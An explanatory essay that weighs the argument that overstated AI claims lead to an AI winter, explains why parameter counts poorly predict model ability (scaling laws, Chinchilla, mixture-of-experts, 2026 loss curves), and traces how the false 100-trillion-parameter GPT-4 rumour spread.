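# Overstated claims about the size and ability of AI models, and the risk of another AI winter

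## The argument that hype leads to an AI winter

In January 2023, a picture spread on social media that showed OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a small dot with 175 billion parameters and its upcoming successor, GPT-4, as a huge disc with 100 trillion. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called such figures "complete bullshit".

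Chip makers, other companies and commentators have published many overstated claims about artificial intelligence (AI), some about how big a system is and others about what it will soon be able to do. Many researchers fear that when such claims prove wrong, the whole field loses credibility and then funding. This is called an "AI winter", and most histories of the field place one in the 1970s and another in the late 1980s. The argument behind this fear has several steps, which people who repeat it tend to treat as one.

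### Parameters, size, compute and ability

A neural network is a long calculation that turns some numbers into others, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. For example, a toy network with three parameters, called weights, could estimate a flat's monthly rent in hundreds of dollars from its number of rooms, its number of balconies and the floor it is on. The network multiplies each input by its own weight and adds up the results. If all three weights are 1, the estimate for a flat with two rooms and one balcony on the third floor is (1 × 2) + (1 × 1) + (1 × 3) = 6, or 600 dollars. If the flat rents for 1,000 dollars, the estimate is 400 dollars too low.

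Training changes the weights to shrink such errors. A simple rule adds to each weight 0.05 × the error × the input that the weight multiplies. Here the weights become 1.4, 1.2 and 1.6, and the estimate rises from 6 to 8.8. A second pass brings it to 9.64. Weights that fit only one flat are useless, so a real training run uses many examples and ends with weights that do fairly well on all of them.

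The same kind of procedure produces large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The inputs are pieces of text converted to numbers, the output is a prediction of the next piece, and the right answer is the piece that actually came next. These models also have biases, which IBM's *What are LLM parameters?* defines as constants that the network adds to a signal passing through it. Training adjusts the biases along with the weights. The University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* material describes a parameter as "simply a number", typically one that takes up 16 or 32 bits. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, none of which a person wrote in as a fact or a rule, and at 16 bits each they fill 350 gigabytes.

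Model size refers only to the number of parameters. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) collected the sizes of 238 notable models and found that language models had grown about 100,000-fold between 2018 and 2022, which helps explain why size became a headline figure.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. One rent estimate takes three multiplications and two additions. Training the toy model on ten thousand flats instead of one thousand increases the compute tenfold, while its size stays at three parameters. Villalobos and colleagues warn that size and training compute are not generally proportional, but add that developers of language models had come to keep the ratio of parameters to training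 text nearly fixed.

Many published compute figures are estimates. The research group Epoch AI, whose data appear in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, rates its confidence in its own estimates. A "confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31. When a developer discloses very little, Epoch may estimate compute from the model's test scores. Such an estimate is not independent evidence that more compute brings more ability.

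Ability is what a system can do on stated tasks, as tests or use have shown. For the toy it might be "within 50 dollars on nine flats out of ten that were absent from the training data". Neither the number three nor the count of operations shows this; someone has to run the test. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, counts it as hype to credit a model with "language understanding" when the evidence is a high score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. One post that carried the January 2023 picture promised that GPT-4 would make ChatGPT "look like a toy" and supported this only with a parameter count.

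### What counts as a winter

An AI winter is a period of several years in which funding for AI research and interest in it both fall sharply. *Ten Years after ImageNet* (2022) similarly defines AI winters as "periods of disillusionment and scarce research funding for AI". A bad year on the stock market is too short to count, and the collapse of one company or technique is too narrow if the rest of the field is still funded.

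The expression "AI winter" was already circulating in 1984, when Drew McDermott of Yale University used it at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence to describe a worst case in which nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. McDermott thought this unlikely. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the printed version of the discussion, records the accompanying joke that someone had asked whether "nuclear winter" meant a cut-off of funding for nuclear weapons.

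### The five premises

Papers that argue hype leads to AI winters tend to do so briefly. Toosi, Saboury and colleagues (2021), in *A brief history of AI*, attribute the first winter to inflated hopes among the media and the public and to false predictions by experts, which together "led to major funding cuts". A single sentence in a footnote to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) attributes the winters to a build-up of hype. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes the mechanism in more detail. Apparent breakthroughs lead researchers to predict rapid progress, and governments and companies invest heavily. Progress then stalls, and the enthusiasm, funding and jobs dry up.

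1. Sellers of AI and commentators on it publish size figures and promises of ability that go beyond the evidence.
2. Non-specialists (journalists, investors, officials and customers without technical training) take these as measures of what the systems can do.
3. The systems then visibly fall short.
4. The disappointment lowers trust in the whole field, including the people in it who promised nothing of the sort.
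5. Funders withdraw.

Conclusion: overstated claims raise the risk of an AI winter.

Whether sellers overstate and whether systems fall short can mostly be checked against the record, for example by seeing whether a promise came true by its stated date. The main obstacle is secrecy, since outsiders cannot check a rumour about a model's size if the company does not disclose it. What non-specialists believe is also a factual question, but answering it takes surveys and experiments, and showing that the size figures caused the belief takes further evidence.

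Premise 4 is entirely causal, and it includes the claim that one firm's failed promise damages others. Marcus (2018) made that claim about driverless cars in *Deep Learning*, warning that if they disappoint after so many promises, the whole field "could be in for a sharp downturn, both in popularity and funding." Premise 5 combines a causal claim with one that is easy to check. Anyone can look up whether investment fell in a given year, but a fall may come from high interest rates, a recession or a new government as easily as from lost trust, and the argument is only about lost trust.

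The effect of hype on funding also depends on whose trust is lost. Roger Schank, another speaker on the 1984 panel, dismissed the opinions of the press and the general public as irrelevant and worried about those of big business, which influences government. If Schank was right, a picture with millions of views could mislead nearly everyone who saw it without affecting research budgets, because the people who set those budgets were paying attention to other things.

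The argument concludes that hype risks causing an AI winter, not that it will cause one. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, an apology for having helped to spread the 100-trillion figure, called such misinformation, taken to the extreme, "the perfect recipe for an AI winter", but its writer said in the next sentence that they expected no winter to come. The two statements are compatible. If an argument has five steps, each 80% likely once the one before it has happened, the chance that all five happen is only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If the first four are certain and the fifth has a 5% chance, the chance that all five happen is 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why strong evidence for the early premises, which are the easiest to document, cannot make up for a weak later one.

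The drop in funding from the peak to the slump may overstate what hype cost the field, because overstated claims also bring money in. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026), on companies that exaggerate their use of AI, describes inflated expectations as speeding up investment before disillusionment sets in. Some of the money that leaves in a slump may be money that sober claims would never have attracted. A fair estimate would compare funding in the slump with the steadier funding that honest claims might have drawn.

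### Where the chain can break

Self-driving cars show that some premises of the argument can hold while another fails. Mitchell cites a 2015 headline predicting that readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020, and Elon Musk's 2019 promise that Tesla would have over a million fully self-driving cars on the road the next year. Neither prediction came true on time. Thais describes the backlash, including a 2022 verdict that "self-driving cars are going nowhere". This is close to the disappointment Marcus had described. Yet Thais also reports that private investment in AI was about $93.5 billion in 2022, 18 times the 2013 figure.

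The comparison is weaker than it looks because two years so far apart can hide a slump in between, but a broader count supports the same conclusion. 虎嗅网's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a study of 914 AI companies on the Chinese business site Huxiu, includes 239 public promises with a stated target year. Their makers kept about 10% of them on time, and 6 out of 95 in self-driving. Funding fell by 67% in computer vision and by 86% within two years in software for automating office routines. Total private investment in AI never stayed at half its earlier level for long, because investors moved their money to the next idea within AI.

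According to those figures, many promises failed and funders did withdraw, but only from the part of the field that had let them down. Investors may never have lost faith in AI as a whole, or they may have lost some faith but kept investing because the possible returns were too large to miss. Investment totals can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't measure trust. The pattern may not continue, since investors can move money within AI only while there is a next idea to fund. The same study rates the 2026 boom as hotter and more concentrated than the 2021 boom.

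Lost trust can also have effects other than a loss of funding. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* describes disillusionment leading to a political reaction, with stricter rules that may hinder real innovation. Tighter regulation of a well-funded field would be a serious consequence of hype, but it would not be an AI winter.

A winter could also arrive by a route that has nothing to do with overstated claims, in which case its arrival would not bear the argument out. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, built a mathematical model of a market with three quantities, supply *x*, demand *y* and investment *z*. The equations give the rate at which each one changes:

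$$\dot{x} = bz - dx \qquad \dot{y} = ry\left(1 - \frac{y}{u}\right) - \alpha xy \qquad \dot{z} = \alpha xy - cz$$

In Roman and Bertolotti's model, investment increases supply (*bz*). Sales depend on both supply and demand (*αxy*), and they use up demand and attract more investment. Without sales, demand recovers towards a ceiling *u*, while supply and investment decline at the rates *d* and *c*. If investment is too high, supply uses up demand faster than demand can recover, sales and then investment fall, and the cycle starts again. When they linked many such markets in a network, so that growth in one technology stimulated growth in neighbouring ones, high investment could produce irregular booms and busts.

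These equations have no term for claims, beliefs or loss of trust, and over-investment alone can produce a bust. Roman and Bertolotti do name disillusionment, regulation and stagnation as things that could turn such a cycle into an AI winter, but these are not part of the mathematics. Their comparison with real booms and busts uses sales of non-fungible tokens, a kind of digital collectible, which are very different from research budgets. The model shows that a bust is possible without broken promises, but gives no estimate of how likely one is.

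In *NLP Meets the World*, Wilson (2025) also worries about unsustainable expectations and advises researchers on how to talk to journalists without raising expectations further. But Wilson relies on an account of the 1980s AI winter by James Hendler, who attributes it to three causes: US government funding cuts made years earlier, AI researchers who disowned their own field's industrial successes, and computer hardware that suddenly became cheap. Broken promises played a part in the funding cuts, but the cheap hardware would have disrupted the field even if its claims had been modest.

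## What a model's size says about its ability

Premise 2 of the argument is that non-specialists take a size figure as a measure of what a system can do. In 2020 they would have been roughly right, because researchers had just found that the number of parameters predicted performance very well for one family of language models. Parameter count became a less reliable guide in 2022, and by the end of 2026 two of the leading laboratories were using a different number to describe their progress.

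### The scaling laws of 2020

A language model is first trained to predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. This stage is called pretraining, and pretraining loss measures how badly the model still predicts text that its developers kept out of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like" and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, 2.30 if it was 10%, and 0 if it was 100%. The model's loss is the average over all tokens.

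Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the network design behind nearly all large language models, at sizes from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. As long as text was plentiful, the loss *L* depended on the number of parameters *N* in a simple way:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Here *N<sub>c</sub>* is a constant fitted to the measurements. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, since 2<sup>−0.076</sup> is about 0.95. Making the network deep and narrow or shallow and wide changed the loss by only a few per cent. The loss on books and Wikipedia articles fell in step with the loss on the web text used for training. A transformer's size therefore predicted its loss fairly well, and a parameter count was a reasonable figure to put in a headline.

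Even so, the gains from size were much smaller than the picture of the small dot and the huge disc suggested. By the same formula, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. Going from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to the rumoured 100 trillion would cut the loss by 38%, and only if the formula, which was fitted to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, still held at that scale.

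Kaplan and colleagues then worked out how best to spend a fixed amount of computation. Running one token through a transformer takes about two operations per parameter, much as one estimate did in the rent example. Working out how to correct the weights afterwards takes roughly twice as much again, which makes six operations per parameter per token. For *N* parameters and *D* tokens, the training compute *C* is

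$$C = 6ND$$

so the same budget can pay for a bigger model or for more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase should go into size. Given ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times bigger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

OpenAI's GPT-3, which appeared a few months later, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, puts GPT-3's training compute at 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG had 530 billion, but each was still trained on about 300 billion tokens.

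### How 70 billion parameters beat 280 billion

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and got a different answer. One of their three methods was to fit this formula to the losses:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because nobody can foresee every word of a text. *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> is the loss added by having too few parameters, and *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup> is the loss added by training on too little text. With the budget fixed at *C* = 6*ND*, doubling the parameters halves the text, which reduces the first added loss and increases the second. The best model has the smallest total loss. All three methods give nearly the same result, that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the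 compute, the best model should be about 3.2 times bigger and trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the size of the test models, since many of those in the 2020 study had fewer than 100 million parameters. They also attribute it to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights (0.05 in the rent example). Developers usually lower this rate on a schedule so that the model settles by the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and treated the loss partway through a long run as the result of a shorter one. The steps were still large at that point, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there. This made shorter runs look worse than they were and distorted the estimate of how model size should grow with the budget.

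To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects. It also beat Gopher on BIG-bench, a collection of reasoning and language tasks, by 65.1% to 54.4%, and outscored the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG on most of the tests they shared.

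Hoffmann and colleagues point out that they compared only two large models, with no runs at sizes in between. Size still matters, because their rule also calls for a larger model when more computing power is available for training. But their result meant that nobody could rank two models by parameter count without knowing how much text each had trained on.

### What GPT-3 and a 100-trillion-parameter model should have cost

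Chinchilla trained on 20 tokens for each parameter, and this ratio became a rule of thumb, *D* = 20*N*. Putting it into the formula for compute gives

$$C = 6N \times 20N = 120N^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \sqrt{\frac{C}{120}}$$

Training GPT-3 took 6 × (175 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (300 × 10<sup>9</sup>) = 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Dividing by 120 and taking the square root gives about 51 billion parameters, which would train on about 1 trillion tokens. By the 2022 rule, OpenAI would have got a better model from the same compute by making it less than a third of the size. GPT-3 had only 1.7 training tokens per parameter. To justify 175 billion parameters under the rule, OpenAI would have needed 3.5 trillion tokens and almost 12 times the compute.

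A dense model is one that uses all its parameters for every token. If it had 100 trillion of them, the rule would require 20 × 10<sup>14</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens, and the compute would be

$$C = 6 \times 10^{14} \times (2 \times 10^{15}) = 1.2 \times 10^{30} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is 12,000 times 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a threshold that lawmakers have used to identify the most powerful models. Finding enough text would also be a problem. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on assembling a training set of 20 trillion tokens, lists how much text was used to train a range of openly available models. The largest amount is 36 trillion tokens, for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and the 100-trillion-parameter model would need more than 50 times as much.

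The calculation extrapolates the 2022 rule a long way. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models of up to 16 billion parameters, and their projections stop at 10 trillion parameters, for which they estimate 216 trillion training tokens and 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. They warn that the uncertainty is large when extrapolating that far.

The result is the compute needed to make good use of 100 trillion parameters, but a company could train a model of that size with much less. Training a dense model that large on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. With one token for every 333 parameters, most of the model's size would be wasted, but the company could still truthfully advertise 100 trillion parameters.

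### Total and active parameters

Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small component that sends each token to only a few of them. Such a model has two sizes. Its total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses for any one token. For these models, *N* in the formula *C* = 6*ND* is the number of active parameters.

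A model can have far more parameters in total than it has active. Trinity Large, one of the models listed in *UberWeb*, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, whereas a dense model with 400 billion parameters would have needed 31 times as much for the same text. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) had already found that models of this kind had many more parameters than dense models but needed much less computation. Google's Switch Transformer reached 1.7 trillion parameters that year, almost ten times as many as GPT-3.

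The compute needed to train a model with 100 trillion total parameters therefore depends on how many are active and how many tokens of text to use per active parameter. The 2022 rule does not settle the second question for mixture-of-experts models. In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the sizes of undisclosed models, considers 60 or 120 tokens per active parameter for a model that uses one parameter in eight. The table uses the 2022 rule's ratio and Nesov's higher ratio of 120.

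| Model with 100 trillion total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 20 tokens per parameter | 100 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 1.2 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 12,000 |
| One in eight active, 20 tokens per active parameter | 12.5 trillion | 250 trillion | 1.9 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 190 |
| One in eight active, 120 tokens per active parameter | 12.5 trillion | 1,500 trillion | 1.1 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 1,100 |

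All three would carry the same headline figure, yet the first costs more than 60 times as much to train as the second.

### What has raised ability since 2022

*Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) reports that the leading models began to shrink in 2023. Before that, parameter counts had risen about 1,000-fold from GPT-1 to GPT-3 and, by Erdil's estimate, another tenfold to GPT-4. OpenAI did not disclose the size of GPT-4o, so Erdil estimated it from the model's price and speed at about 200 billion parameters, an eighth to a tenth of GPT-4, and said the figure could be wrong by a factor of two. Models with published sizes are firmer evidence. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion, both outscored the original GPT-4 on an index that combines many tests.

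This is partly because customers began using these systems on a huge scale. The Chinchilla rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't include the cost of running the model. A company that expects to answer billions of questions can save money by training a smaller model for much longer than the rule advises. Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter version was trained on 36 trillion tokens, while the rule's 20 tokens per parameter would have meant 34 billion. Companies also use distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a large one.

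Reinforcement learning can also improve a model without adding parameters. After pretraining, developers give the model tasks such as mathematics problems or programming exercises, score its attempts, and adjust the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the spread of reinforcement learning and of "reasoning" models, which write out long workings before they answer.

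The reasoning a model writes out uses computation when the model is run, and it raises the model's ability without further training. It also favours smaller models. Erdil gives the example of a model that produces ten tokens of reasoning for each token the user sees. At that rate each token has to be cheap and quick to produce, which is hard with a very large model.

Better data also helps. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that more text would improve models only if it was of high quality, and Raschka expects some future gains to come from mundane decisions such as how much computer code to include in the training data.

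### The loss curves of 2026

For years the big laboratories kept most of these details secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed that developers use this measure to compare models and agree on safety standards. (Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss.) overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of Raschka's example, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model.

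Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss curve is nearly flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must therefore have come after pretraining. This fits the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, which describes developers turning from ever larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning. But from GPT-5.3 onwards, the loss falls steeply. Mowshowitz also reports a worry that the curve's shape is partly an artefact, because OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text and changed how its models split text into tokens. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

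On 4 December, Anthropic responded with its own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to using loss to set a limit on AI development because it leaves out reinforcement learning.

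In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet score 130, 133 and 140 at nearly equal loss. GPT-4.5 reached a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3. A limit on pretraining loss set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

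Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a minimum level of ability but sets no maximum. A limit on loss alone might also push companies towards weaker pretrained models with more reinforcement learning afterwards, which could be less safe. Since each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, outsiders can compare the shapes of companies' loss curves but not their heights. Kaplan would rather test a model's ability after all training, test whether it can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research.

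These objections apply to using loss as the only measure of ability. Lower loss still tends to go with higher ability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's charts, notes that an unreleased model from November has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a much higher ability score than Anthropic's best released model.

Neither company chose parameter counts for this purpose, and there are good reasons not to. Pretraining loss reflects the data, the algorithms and the length of training as well as the model's size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models with the same pretraining loss performed similarly on a range of tasks, even if they differed in size and amount of training text. A limit on size would also be easy to get round, because a company could keep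 the parameter count fixed and improve everything else. Commercial secrecy probably matters too. Pachocki acknowledges that even the loss figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, and a parameter count would reveal more about what a model costs to run.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish also disclosed on the same day that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. Some had used much less. Outsiders had generally overestimated the figure, and McCandlish, the other lead author of the 2020 scaling laws, attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms.

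According to backslashN, the figure includes reinforcement learning. "Most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov argues that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. But Nesov had to revise an earlier guess of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for one line of Claude models, which lowered the estimate of their size from about 650 billion active parameters to about 450 billion. When outsiders estimate a model's size from its presumed compute, any error in the compute figure leads to an error in the size estimate.

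Computation still matters. McCandlish calls it an important foundation for AI research, and Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That total covers far more than the final training run of each model. Some better algorithms may also be worthwhile only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense one in a small training run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger.

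### What a bigger model still does better

With the same design and training text, a larger model usually predicts better. It also needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). GPT-4.5, which Mowshowitz describes as larger than its contemporaries, beat GPT-4o by ten points on Kaplan's figures. Reinforcement learning helped o3 more, putting it 22 points ahead of GPT-4o at almost the same loss, but developers can combine it with a larger model. Erdil expected larger models to pull ahead on hard problems once users could afford long reasoning, because small ones may become less coherent over long texts.

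Larger models can also store more facts. A model that cannot look things up must rely on its parameters, so some outsiders estimate undisclosed sizes from how many obscure facts a model can recall. But a larger model does not always recall more. Chinchilla correctly answered 35.5% of a set of factual questions from memory, compared with 28.2% for Gopher, which had four times the parameters but less than a quarter of the training text.

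Larger models cost more to run because they need more computation. At two operations per parameter, GPT-3 needs about 350 billion operations to produce one token, and a dense model of 100 trillion parameters would need 200 trillion. Erdil guessed in 2024 that a version of GPT-4 scaled up to about 100 trillion parameters could cost around $3,000 per million output tokens, when GPT-4o cost $10. Erdil thought most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters and more reasoning, because the larger model would cost nearly as much as hiring a person.

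### What to infer from a size figure alone

A model's parameter count gives a good estimate of the storage it needs. At 16 bits each, 100 trillion parameters take up 200 terabytes, whether the model is dense or not. A count of active parameters also gives a rough idea of the computation needed for each token of output, while a count of total parameters gives only an upper limit on that computation. An announcement that doesn't specify which count it means is best read as giving the total, because that number is larger and more impressive.

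When one developer releases several models at the same time, built and trained in the same way, the largest probably predicts text best, with a loss a few per cent lower for each doubling in size. Size is not a reliable guide when the models come from different developers or different years. In 2024 a model with 70 billion parameters outscored the original GPT-4, which Erdil took to be about 25 times as large.

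If nobody outside the company has tested a model, its number of parameters is no evidence of its ability. Developers fix that number before training begins, so an untrained model is already full size, but its output is gibberish.

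## How size figures have been publicised since 2020

In 2022, DeepMind showed with Chinchilla how little a parameter count reveals, but companies kept advertising these counts and commentators kept repeating them. Premise 1 of the argument holds that both groups publish claims that go beyond the evidence. Claims about size have misled people in four ways. Some figures were true but almost uninformative. Others began as plans, machine limits, or rumours or estimates, then spread as if someone had announced a finished model of that size.

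### The size records of 2021

GPT-3's success led developers to compete publicly over model size. In January 2021 Google researchers announced the Switch Transformer, with 1.6 trillion parameters (some later accounts give 1.7 trillion). In June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion, ten times as many as GPT-3. In October Microsoft and Nvidia presented MT-NLG, with 530 billion, as the largest "monolithic" language model. The word "monolithic" excluded mixture-of-experts models such as Switch Transformer and Wu Dao 2.0, which had more parameters in total.

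All three figures were accurate, but they did not show how capable the models were. MT-NLG had the smallest advertised size of the three, although it did far more computation per token than Switch Transformer. Within half a year, the much smaller Chinchilla had outperformed MT-NLG.

The technology site VentureBeat said in August 2021 that more parameters make a model more sophisticated. In the same article, Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the American chip maker Cerebras, described "1,000 times larger models requiring more than 1,000 times more compute". His description is fair for dense models trained on more and more text, but it does not fit the article's own example of growth, the Switch Transformer, which was a mixture-of-experts model.

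The real growth in model size also made wilder figures believable. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 117 times as many a year later. Another increase by the same factor would give about 20 trillion, and 100 trillion no longer looks absurd next to that.

### Cerebras's "brain-scale" computer

On 24 August 2021 Cerebras (2021) announced what it called the first "brain-scale" AI system. One CS-2, a machine the size of a dorm-room refrigerator built around a single giant chip, could now support a model with 120 trillion parameters. The company pointed out that the human brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and called parameters "synapse equivalents", which is a loose comparison.

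The 120 trillion figure was the number of parameters that would fit in Cerebras's largest memory unit. These units sat outside the chip, held the model's weights and sent them to the chip as needed. Cerebras rated the smallest version, with 4 terabytes, for 200 billion parameters and the largest, with 2.4 petabytes (2,400 terabytes), for 120 trillion. Both work out at 20 bytes per parameter. A 16-bit weight takes up only 2 bytes, but a training run also has to store several running values for each weight, which presumably explains the rest.

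Cerebras did not say that anyone had trained such a model, but its wording was inconsistent. Near the top of the announcement it said the machine supports models of "over 120 trillion parameters", and further down it said "up to 120 trillion". It also quoted Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who said of language models that "the more parameters, the better the results". In 2021 the scaling laws supported that view, at least for models with plenty of text to train on, but the Chinchilla result weakened it seven months after the announcement.

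The press dropped the qualification. TechRadar's headline, "The world's largest chip is creating AI networks larger than the human brain", suggested that such networks already existed, but the article reported only that linked machines "can support" networks of that scale.

Cerebras's next chip, the WSE-3, appeared in March 2024. The trade site All About Industries put its computing power at 125 petaflops and said this was enough to train models of up to 24 trillion parameters. That limit is one-fifth of the one given for the previous chip, even though the WSE-3 is faster, so neither limit can measure how powerful the chip is.

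A machine that can hold a model's weights may still be thousands of times too slow to train it. By the 2022 rule, training a dense model of 24 trillion parameters takes 120 × (2.4 × 10<sup>13</sup>)<sup>2</sup>, or about 6.9 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations. A single 125-petaflop chip, running at its full speed of 1.25 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, would need about 17,500 years. Customers link many chips together, which shortens the time, and a mixture-of-experts design would cut the work greatly.

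### The 100-trillion rumour

Feldman was also the source of the figure for GPT-4. In August 2021, the month of the Cerebras launch, Wired published an article by Will Knight in which Feldman said, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters". He added that it would not be ready for several years. Feldman was speaking second-hand about a model that OpenAI had not yet built, and his company had just announced hardware for models of that size. The figure also matched the number of synapses given in Cerebras's publicity. It is not known whether OpenAI gave Feldman the number or he settled on it after a vaguer conversation.

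Alberto Romero, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, read the Wired article and in September 2021 published "GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters—500x the Size of GPT-3". The title omitted Feldman's "about" and did not name Feldman as the source. Romero quoted the remark in full in the article, but then wrote that GPT-4 would come out in "a few years", where Feldman had said "several".

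That small change altered which model the number referred to. A model due in a few years was OpenAI's next product, while one several years away could be almost anything. Romero later thought Feldman might have meant a successor to GPT-4, since nobody would call a year and a half "several" years. The article drew about 100,000 views, mostly through Google searches, at a time when Wired was the only other source.

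Sam Altman soon denied the figure in an online question-and-answer session for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. He had asked the audience not to publish the discussion, so the denial reached the public only through leaks. Romero waited until April 2022 to write that GPT-4 would not have 100 trillion parameters. He then added a notice to his original article saying that it was out of date, and corrected the figure again in November. The April article drew about 200,000 views, twice as many as the original.

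The correction seemed to have worked until OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Millions of people who had never heard of parameters then wanted to know what was coming next. The charts with the dot and the disc had existed for some time, but they now spread more widely than before. Two of them together received 5 million views on Twitter, and versions appeared on LinkedIn and Reddit.

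By then the charts gave no source or date and did not mention the denials. Their figure for GPT-3, 175 billion, was correct, which made the GPT-4 figure look equally reliable. Some charts also used GPT-3 to represent ChatGPT, which viewers had perhaps tried that week. This encouraged people to assume that GPT-4 would be more capable than ChatGPT by the same ratio as the two areas. One person who posted a chart called it "frightening" in the caption.

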